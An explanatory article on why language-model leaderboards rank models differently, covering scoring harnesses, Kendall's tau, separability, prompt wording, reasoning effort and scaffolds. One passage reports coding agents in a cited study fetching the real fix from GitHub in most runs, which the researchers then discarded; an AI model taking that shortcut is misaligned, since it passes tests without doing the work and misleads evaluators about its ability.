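# Why language-model leaderboards disagree, and why the top models are hard to tell apart

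## How a leaderboard turns answers into a ranking

A language-model leaderboard is a published table that ranks language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by how well they perform. Most leaderboards use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Other leaderboards use votes from people who compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer.

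Leaderboards often rank the same models in different orders, partly because the models have different strengths. If one writes better prose and another writes better code, a prose leaderboard and a coding leaderboard should rank them differently. The rest of the disagreement comes from measurement, which includes the many small decisions about how to turn answers into a ranking and the luck of which questions are on the test.

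### One result, from question to rank

The benchmark HLE-Diamond can illustrate the process. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI made it by refining an older test, Humanity's Last Exam, into 1,000 items, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Anyone who puts it on a leaderboard has already chosen to count these items and leave others out. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, lists the settings for the next steps on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

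The harness is the software that prompts a model, collects its answers and marks them. It turns each question into a prompt by adding instructions, and whoever runs the test decides how to word them. Multiple-choice tests leave even more open. Their makers fix the questions and the correct answers, but *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) lists what they do not fix: the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the harness reads the answer from the model's text or takes the option to which the model assigns the highest likelihood. Parupudi ran 12 models on 3,679 items under 26 combinations of these choices, all of them in use in published evaluations, and four different models came first under at least one combination. Two of the four won only one combination each, by one item and by three, which are margins too small to mean much. The other two shared the remaining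 24 and usually won by a wide margin.

The evaluator then runs the model. Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and the evaluator has to choose the level. When it launched version 5 of its composite index in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much. Scores also depend on whether the model can use tools and how many attempts it gets. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis gives models no tools and one attempt at each item.

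Longer tasks, such as repairing software, also need a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model tools and runs it through the steps. The score then measures the model and the scaffold together, so two leaderboards that use different scaffolds can score the same model differently without anyone noticing why. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compares coding agents in this way, with Google's model running in Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's models in Anthropic's Claude Code.

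The next step is marking. HLE-Diamond asks for open answers, so a second language model decides whether each answer matches the reference answer. Other benchmarks use software tests. Some benchmarks give partial credit, but on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark in the same index, an attempt that fails any one blocking check scores zero.

The marks fill a table known as the response matrix, which shows which model got which item right. It has a row for each model and a column for each item. Real ones are large. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, built one from 12 models and 41,871 items, or about half a million marks. An invented one with three models and five items is enough to show how it works:

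| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |

Averaging each row puts B first, then A, then C. Item 1 has no effect on that order, since all three models got it right. Without items 4 and 5, the same answers would put A first with 100%, followed by B with 67% and C with 33%.

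The same thing happens with real scores. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the HLE-Diamond reasoning items right. On the knowledge items, Claude Opus 5.5 got 58% and GPT-6 Astra got 50%. Weighting the two sets equally gives overall scores of 68% and 64%, and the four-point lead comes entirely from the knowledge items. A leaderboard that used only the reasoning items would show a tie.

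Many leaderboards simply rank models by their average scores. A composite leaderboard first combines several benchmarks, and its makers must decide how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis gives HLE-Diamond a weight of 10%, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 68% contributes 6.8 points to its index score of 58, and its four-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark adds only 0.4 of a point to its lead on the index.

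Even sorting models by score requires a choice about how to handle ties. Artificial Analysis named Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint leaders in the September version of its index, with 53 each. Arena (2026), which ranks models by votes, gives every model its own rank. On 22 November, it listed Gemini 4 Neon third and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth, although both scored 1,512.

### The main kinds of leaderboard

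The simplest leaderboards use a fixed set of questions. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) explains that an early one, the Open LLM Leaderboard, aimed to test any model under exactly the same setup, down to the order of the questions. A current example is the HLE-Diamond table at Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led it by mid-November 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Every model on these leaderboards gets the same questions, so the response matrix has no gaps, and anyone who has it can check exactly where two models differ.

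In a human-vote arena such as Arena, visitors write the prompts, see answers from two models and vote for the better one, so there is no answer key or fixed list of items. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the wins and losses into a rating for each model. On 22 November, Arena's text board held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502.

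Agent-task boards give models long jobs to finish, usually with tools. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched one, GDPx, in November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and rank GPT-6.2 Astra first. They left out industries like government and real estate because they wanted the fields where the strongest models would matter most, so the test reflects their judgment of what matters.

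These boards tend to have few items because each item takes a lot of work to write and run. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of jobs at a computer's command line, has 66 tasks, so each task is worth about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for a question on HLE-Diamond.

Some boards mix the kinds. Since June 2026, Arena has run one that ranks models on their behaviour in real working sessions, using signals such as how often users correct them. The definitions of these signals can change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in October the site stopped measuring how quickly a model recovers from a failed command and began counting failures per command. The change moved many models in the ranking. This ranking also differs considerably from the one on the text board. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that Claude Fable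 5.2 was first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth on the working-session board in late November.

The last kind is the composite index, which combines several evaluations into one score. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine evaluations in four groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each group counts for a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model first of 74 with a score of 65. A composite score can hide large differences in how its evaluations rank models. At the October launch, six different models led at least one of the nine evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5, which came first overall, led only three.

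### Kendall's tau

To say how far two rankings agree, researchers often use Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and check whether the two boards put that pair in the same order. Then subtract the pairs in opposite order from the pairs in the same order, and divide by the number of pairs. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in opposite order and $n$ models,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

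Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1. A value of 0 means the boards agree on half the pairs and disagree on the other half.

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one board and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. The top two have swapped places, and so have the bottom two. Of the ten pairs of models, eight are in the same order on both boards and two are reversed, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

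Real boards can do much worse than that at the top. Take four models that appeared on both Arena's text board and the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026:

| Model | Index score | Arena text rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1,502 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 1,512 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1,527 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 1,507 |

The boards rank two of the six pairs in the same order (both Gemini models beat Claude Opus 5.5) and the other four in opposite orders, so tau is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. Four models are far too few to judge either board, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at high effort on Arena but at maximum effort in the index. Still, a buyer choosing among these four would find them in a very different order on each board.

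A swap between first and second place lowers tau as much as a swap between two neighbours at the bottom, though most readers care only about the swap at the top. Including some weak models raises tau, because almost any test will rank them below the strong ones.

Tau can also be used to compare rankings from two parts of the same test. Zhou and colleagues split their test data in two, ranked the 12 models on each part and compared the rankings. Several of the statistical methods they tried gave a tau of 0.97, which means that one of the 66 pairs of models changed order. That is very stable, but the 12 included four fairly weak models, which the researchers had added to make differences between items visible.

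### Disagreement and poor separability

Zhou and colleagues open their paper with two easily confused complaints about benchmarks. The first is that leaderboards disagree, putting the same models in different orders. The second is poor separability, which means that a benchmark's measurement error is too large for it to tell models apart reliably. A leaderboard with this problem can't support its own ranking, regardless of how other leaderboards rank the models.

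Measurement error is unavoidable because every score comes from a limited sample of items or votes, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The typical size of this chance error is called the standard error. Arena publishes a margin around each rating, and its *ranking method* explains how the site turns these margins into a "rank spread", the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. Arena calculates the best rank using the top of that model's margin and the bottom of every other model's, and does the reverse for the worst rank. In mid-November the leader on Arena had a rating of 1,526 ± 10 and the runner-up 1,522 ± 5, and both had a rank spread of 1 to 3. The model in fourth place could have been anywhere from third to tenth.

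Few leaderboards clearly separate their top models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that 12 had more than one model in the leading tier, meaning the top models that cannot be reliably ranked from the data. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, 13 models were in that tier. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that on two other coding leaderboards, SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench, the published counts are not enough to distinguish any two of the top five models.

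Whether a leaderboard can separate the top models depends on the test as much as on the models. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of German-language benchmarks for public administration, has a clear winner in summarization, but in question answering the top model is indistinguishable from 15 others.

Poor separability alone can make leaderboards disagree. Suppose two boards measure the same skill with separate samples of items, and two models are close in that skill. If each board has a probability $p$ of putting the better model first, the boards disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 18% if $p$ is 0.9, and 48% if the models are so close that $p$ is only 0.6. If every pair of models in a table were that close, the expected tau between the two boards would be just 0.04. Someone comparing the boards would probably conclude, wrongly, that they test different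 things.

Before explaining why two leaderboards disagree about a pair of models, it makes sense to check whether each one can separate the pair. *FrontierMat* (2026), a materials-science benchmark, gives an example. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test, MaScQA, and 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat*. A gap of 0.1 points is hardly evidence for either order, so there would have been little to explain even if the two tests had ranked the models in opposite orders.

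On the November boards, Gemini 4 Carbon was 25 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Arena but five points behind it on the composite index. The Arena gap is larger than two margins of ±10 combined, so this looks like a real difference between what Arena's visitors like and what the index tests, and more votes would not remove it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon also swapped places between the two boards, but chance could easily account for that, because they were one point apart on the index and 15 apart on Arena, where margins of ±10 would overlap.

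## How much rankings differ, and how agreement falls among the top models

A tau over four models, like the one above, is weak evidence about leaderboards in general. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks, with results up to January 2024. It examined benchmark agreement testing, in which benchmark makers check a new benchmark by comparing its ranking of models with the ranking on an established one. They usually take high agreement as a sign that both benchmarks measure the same thing, and low agreement as a sign that the new one measures something different. Perlitz and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on which established benchmark and which models the makers choose.

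### Agreement between whole rankings

Perlitz and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau for every pair among seven well-known benchmarks, using 20 randomly chosen models. The lowest value was 0.36, between Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and LMSys Arena, the forerunner of today's Arena. The highest was 0.87, between LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) includes a simple way to interpret such numbers. If there are no ties,

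$$\text{share of pairs in the same order} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

A tau of 0.36 means that two benchmarks rank 68% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.87 means they do so for about 94%. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so about 61 pairs are reversed at a tau of 0.36 and about 12 at 0.87.

A benchmark can look good or mediocre depending on which benchmark it is compared with. AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with LMSys Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, even though LMSys Arena and MT-Bench agreed closely with each other.

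Some of this disagreement is to be expected, since human voters and multiple-choice questions reward different things. A fairer test is whether benchmarks of the same skill agree. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, ran 11 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks in three domains: mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. They proposed three metrics for judging a benchmark. One of them, cross-benchmark ranking consistency, is the average tau between a benchmark and the others in its domain:

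$$\text{CBRC}(B_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \tau(r_i, r_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of benchmarks in the domain and $r_i$ is the ranking of the models on benchmark $B_i$.

Within domains, the taus ranged from 0.99 for two sets of olympiad mathematics problems to 0.43 for IFBench and MMLU-Pro. The last two test different skills, since IFBench checks whether models follow instructions and MMLU-Pro mostly checks knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.6 points higher than a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on IFBench but 15.4 points lower on MMLU-Pro, which looks like a real difference between the models.

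The reported taus should be read with some caution, because they don't always match the scores in the same paper. Calculated from those scores, tau is 0.78 for IFBench and MMLU-Pro, and 0.96 for SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, where Qian and colleagues give 0.69. For two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC, the paper overstates tau, giving 0.62 when the scores yield about 0.50.

Cybersecurity has a clearer case of two benchmarks disagreeing about the same skills. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify who carried out an attack. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared their rankings of the same 10 models and found a tau of 0.29 for the first skill and 0.24 for the second. The two benchmarks have different rules for extracting answers, handling aliases and awarding marks, which may explain much of the disagreement.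 Even so, a single factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across the tasks in the paper's audit, so tasks can largely agree about which models are strong and still rank particular models differently.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) also describe benchmarks that test similar skills but produce contradictory rankings. They propose giving every model the same training before each test.

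### How the choice of models changes tau

Perlitz and colleagues found that rankings agreed less on models next to each other in rank, such as third to seventh, than on the same number of models picked at random. The difference was largest for small groups.

An invented example shows how much a wide range of models can raise tau. Suppose 20 models fall into four groups of five, from very strong to very weak. Two benchmarks always agree on the order of the groups, but within each group, each benchmark independently ranks the models at random. Of the 190 pairs of models, 150 are between groups, and the benchmarks always agree on their order. They agree on the other 40 only half the time, so on average those pairs cancel out. The expected tau is 150/190, or 0.79, the same value Perlitz and colleagues found between two real benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. A tau that high could therefore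 come from benchmarks with no information about which of two similar models is better. Among only the top five models in this example, the average tau would be 0.

The measured agreement between two benchmarks also depends on the number of models compared. With small sets of models, the standard deviation of tau across random selections was close to 0.25, so two researchers comparing the same pair of benchmarks could easily get 0.4 and 0.8 just by picking different models. For LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, tau varied from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models Perlitz and colleagues included.

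They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and comparing a new benchmark with an aggregate of several established ones. They advise against fixed cut-offs for "high" agreement, such as 0.7 or 0.8, partly because researchers use different measures. On the same data, Pearson correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, was about 0.2 higher than tau. They suggest instead checking whether a benchmark agrees with the reference about as well as other benchmarks do. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

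Tau can be stable over the full range of models even when benchmarks disagree about the top ones, as the coin-toss example shows. Perlitz and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. Tau is unreliable for a group of only five, so it has to be averaged over many such groups or many benchmarks.

A tau based on only a few models is weak evidence, as a recent comparison of five models shows. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had models play 14 dialogue games, including Taboo and Wordle, in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. They compared five models' ranking on the English games with four other rankings. Tau was 0.60 with Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of finding information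 on the web. They say they would expect this decline if the games measure something that existing benchmarks miss, but warn that five models are too few for statistical significance.

Five models make only ten pairs, so every reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2. Of the 120 possible ways to order five models, 14 have a tau of at least 0.60 with any given ranking. A random order would therefore reach 0.60 about 12% of the time, and at least one of four independent random orders would reach it 39% of the time.

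The scores behind the 0.00 show how little it would take to change it:

| Model | Dialogue games in English | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 83.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 68.2 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.8 | 83.4 |

If GPT-5.4 had scored 1.1 points higher on BrowseComp, it would have come first there and tau would have been 0.40. If the bottom three models on the games, which are within 3.4 points of each other, had also finished in reverse order, tau would have been 1. Hakimov and colleagues ran the games only once in each language and caution against reading anything into small differences. The BrowseComp scores came from the models' developers, who didn't all test the same way. The games may well measure something different, but these taus are very weak evidence for it.

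### Score spreads and changes in rank

Models can change places easily when a benchmark gives them all similar scores. The second metric in *Benchmark²*, the discriminability score, is meant to capture how well a benchmark spreads models out:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}}\sqrt{\text{share of pairs more than 2 points apart}}$$

In this formula $\bar{s}$ is the models' average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores.

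The 11 models averaged 19.39% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The standard deviation was 14.83 points, and 51 of the 55 pairs of models were more than 2 points apart. AIME 2024's discriminability score is therefore (14.83/19.39) × √(51/55), or 0.74. The score for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was only 0.16.

Almost all of that difference comes from dividing by the average score. The standard deviation on MATH-500 was 11.9 points, not much lower than on AIME, but the models' average score was above 71%. A hard test can therefore get a much better discriminability score than an easy one without spreading the models much further apart.

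The 2-point threshold is a bigger problem, because it is the same however many questions a test has. One question on AIME is worth 3.3 points, so any two models with different scores count as meaningfully different. Qwen2.5 7B got four questions right and Qwen3 1.7B got three, which counts as a real gap even though one lucky answer could have closed it. On MATH-500, two models must differ by more than ten questions to pass the same threshold. Much weaker evidence is therefore enough on the shorter test, and some of what the metric counts as discrimination could be noise.

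The third metric, capability alignment deviation, looks at individual questions. Qian and colleagues compare models of different sizes from the same family and count inversions, cases where the larger model gets a question wrong and the smaller one gets it right. The score is

$$\text{CAD} = e^{-12 \times \text{inversion rate}}$$

so a benchmark with no inversions gets 1. AIME scored 0.85, which corresponds to inversions in about 1.4% of comparisons. SIQA, a test of social reasoning, scored 0.23, or about 12%. Difficulty probably helps AIME here as well, since small models solve so few of its questions that they rarely get a chance to beat a larger one. AIME came first of all 15 benchmarks when Qian and colleagues combined the three metrics, even though it can measure a model's score only in steps of 3.3 points.

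Benchmarks with very different spreads also appear in a study of judge models, the language models that mark other models' answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on three benchmarks by checking how often their verdicts matched the reference labels. Because a judge would match some labels by guessing, they scored the judges with Cohen's kappa:

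$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Benchmark | Items | What the judge must identify | Lowest and highest kappa | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | The answer human experts preferred | 0.376 to 0.511 | 13.5 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | The chosen answer over the rejected one | 0.616 to 0.898 | 28.1 |
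| JudgeBench | 350 | The objectively correct answer | 0.271 to 0.875 | 60.4 |

The rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. In the study's table of ranks, 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 moved in the opposite direction, from seventeenth to fifth.

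Those moves look less contradictory next to the scores. Llama ranked 12 places above MiniMax on MT-Bench but scored only 3.5 points higher, while on JudgeBench it scored 43 points lower. JudgeBench gives strong evidence that MiniMax is better at spotting correct answers. Llama could still be better at predicting what people prefer, though MT-Bench gives fairly weak evidence of that.

Tau computed from the ranks is 0.72 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only 0.36 between JudgeBench and MT-Bench and 0.33 between RewardBench and MT-Bench. MT-Bench has the narrowest spread and agrees least with the others, although its focus on human preference may also contribute to the low agreement.

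### Agreement among the strongest models

JudgeBench and RewardBench share nine of their top ten judges but order them quite differently. Among the top ten judges on JudgeBench, tau between the two benchmarks is only 0.16, compared with 0.71 among the other eleven. RewardBench barely separates the best judges, since its top eight score within 2.7 points of each other.

Leaderboards usually agree broadly on which models are strong and which are weak, but they agree much less when only the strong models are compared. Perlitz and colleagues remark that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three.

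However, their figures show the least agreement in the middle of the ranking, where average tau was below 0.2, compared with about 0.3 among the strongest models and just under 0.5 among the weakest. The weakest models had more varied scores, which may have made them easier to rank. Agreement may therefore depend more on how close the models' scores are than on how near the models are to the top. Today's top models often have very close scores, as *SOTA or Luck?* shows with its crowded leading tiers.

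Models can score close together on one benchmark and far apart on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected published scores from before April 2026 for 34 models. Models that did well on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, generally did well on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark (Pearson correlation 0.72). But the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified and spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Comparing how the two benchmarks rank those five therefore means comparing a near-tie with a much clearer order.

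Chance doesn't explain all of the disagreement at the top. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared methods of measuring how persuasive models are, using Spearman's rho, another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Across the eight most reliable methods, average rho was 0.35 among ten models run locally and 0.00 among five accessed through an API. Most methods ranked the smallest models near the bottom but ordered the rest differently. Correcting for the unreliability of each method raised the overall average only from 0.25 to 0.29, so the methods were probably measuring different things. Five models is again a small group, but the 0.00 is an average over 28 pairs of methods.

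A benchmark can also separate strong models clearly if it is hard enough. On *FrontierMat*, 39% of the problems were too hard for every general-purpose model tested. The researchers randomly redrew the set of problems 10,000 times and ranked five of those models each time. GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of the rankings. Its lead on this benchmark is therefore fairly secure, but a different model could come first on another materials-science benchmark.

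## Prompts, tools and other run settings

Changing the prompt, the tools or another run setting doesn't always change the ranking. If the change raised every model's score by the same amount, the order would stay the same. A change reorders models only when it helps some more than others, as in this invented example:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 72% |
| B | 64% | 76% |

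Prompt 2 adds 2 points to A's score and 12 to B's, so B goes from 6 points behind to 4 points ahead.

The score of model $m$ under setting $s$ has four parts:

$$x_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, $a_m$ is how far the model generally scores above or below it, and $b_s$ is how much the setting helps or hurts all models. The last part, $c_{ms}$, is the extra effect of that setting on that model, which statisticians call an interaction. When two models run under the same setting, $\mu$ and $b_s$ cancel out of the gap between them:

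$$x_{As} - x_{Bs} = (a_A - a_B) + (c_{As} - c_{Bs})$$

If the models are nearly equal in general, even a small interaction can decide which comes first.

### Prompt wording, answer order and worked examples

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They shuffled the answer options, moved every right answer to the same position, and replaced the letters A to D with other symbols. They also changed how the harness reads the answer, the wording of the instructions, and the worked examples before the question.

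They report rank changes of up to eight places. Llama 2 7B Chat rose from tenth to second when every right answer was B, as its score rose from 46% to 69%. Their results also include a bigger jump, from last to first, by the non-chat version of Llama 2 7B when every right answer was A, because it strongly favoured A. Tau between this ranking and the original was 0.45, and 10 of the 15 reversed pairs involved that model.

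A sensible leaderboard wouldn't put every right answer in the same position, so these results mainly show how biased the models were. Shuffling the options is more realistic. On three subjects, it moved Yi-6B from third to ninth. But the 11 models scored only 24% to 45% on those subjects, where guessing would give 25%, so their order could easily change anyway. Replacing the letters with symbols on the full test gave a tau of 0.69 for one set of symbols and 0.73 for another.

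Other changes barely affected the ranking. Tau stayed above 0.9 when the prompt ended with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", and trivial or off-topic worked examples also made little difference.

More thorough rewording can have larger effects. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write about 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each of 25 tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Changing only the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%.

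These are extreme cases. With 200 paraphrases, each task has almost 20,000 pairs of paraphrases, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 items, so some pairs would disagree badly by chance. A fairer summary is Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all the paraphrases and runs from 0 to 1. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder ones.

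Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that prompt formatting alone could change the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 points. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so any fixed format will favour some models.

### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

Some of this sensitivity comes from rigid marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 versions of the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, they first treated the option each model gave the highest likelihood as its answer. The rankings of four open models under different prompts then had an average correlation of only 0.30. When a judge model marked the written answers instead, the correlation was 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation rose only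 from 0.15 to 0.50, so rigid marking doesn't explain all of the sensitivity.

A judge model also needs a prompt, and the wording of that prompt can change the rankings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions and compared the resulting rankings of four models. On SQuAD v2, a question-answering test, tau was just 0.18.

Models that reason before they answer seem less sensitive to prompts. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard prompts of HELM, a well-known evaluation framework, with several alternatives. It tested six models on seven benchmarks, and using each model's best prompt changed the ranking on five of the benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 21.0% to 35.3%, while o3 Mini went from 34.0% to 34.7%. HELM's standard prompt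 didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, but o3 Mini reasons anyway, so it presumably had less to gain from a prompt that did.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score across all models from 61.4% to 66.2%. Adding automatically chosen worked examples brought it only to 66.3%.

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss, a newer reasoning model, scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. The test has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much between runs with identical settings. Strong reasoning models therefore seem fairly insensitive to the prompt on simple question-and-answer tests. However, this evidence covers very few models and could easily miss an effect of two or three points, which would be enough to change the order at the top of a leaderboard.

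### Temperature, reasoning effort and token limits

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. The four harnesses Epoch AI compared have default temperatures from 0 to 1. A model's answers vary more between runs at higher temperatures, but they can still differ at zero. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which the same coding agent's scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points across repeated runs at temperature zero.

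Reasoning effort can have much larger effects. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on data work for large companies, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.6 at low effort, 49.6 at medium, 55.5 at high and 59.5 at extra-high. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max didn't improve beyond medium. A leaderboard that runs every model at medium effort would probably show a smaller lead for Claude than one that runs each model at its maximum.

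More effort can also lower a score. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised five models' scores by between 2.7 and 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7 points. In some of the tasks, a shared workspace contains a hidden problem that nobody is responsible for fixing. On 28 of these, Kimi passed 52% of runs at its default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace.

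A run setting can affect two models very differently without changing their order. On *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The gap grew by 22 points, but Sol was far ahead at both levels.

Some apparent effects of effort are noise. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times at each of four effort levels on a particle-physics analysis. The model averaged 36% of the expert reference score at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at maximum. The three runs at medium effort ranged from 8% to 89%, a much wider spread than the differences between those averages.

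Reasoning uses tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and a low token limit can cut off an answer before the model finishes. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, but some companies that host the model allow fewer. At another host, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so all three levels performed the same.

### Tools and scaffolds

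Tool access can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, coding agents could use the web, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han threw those runs out and blocked internet access.

Scaffolds differ in their tools, instructions and how they manage a long task. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, with reasoning turned off. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, excluding attempts affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 69% and 75%, so it ranked above Claude with ReAct but below it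 with the three-role scaffold.

ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of web search. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and helped Claude Opus 4.7 by almost the same amount, so much of the 28-point difference may come from the tools.

Liu and Han compared three popular coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs to see how much scores changed by chance. This is how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified two of their models solved in each of two runs:

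| Scaffold | HY4-Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 26, 24 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Code | 23, 24 | 24, 23 |
| OpenCode | 21, 24 | 27, 27 |

HY4-Preview won both runs with mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash won both with OpenCode. However, 45 tasks are too few to be conclusive. On 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about equally well with all three scaffolds.

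Liu and Han found mostly small differences between scaffolds. On the larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered about as many results as rerunning the same one. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode. Some of its responses hit the output limit, and OpenCode doesn't let a model continue after that.

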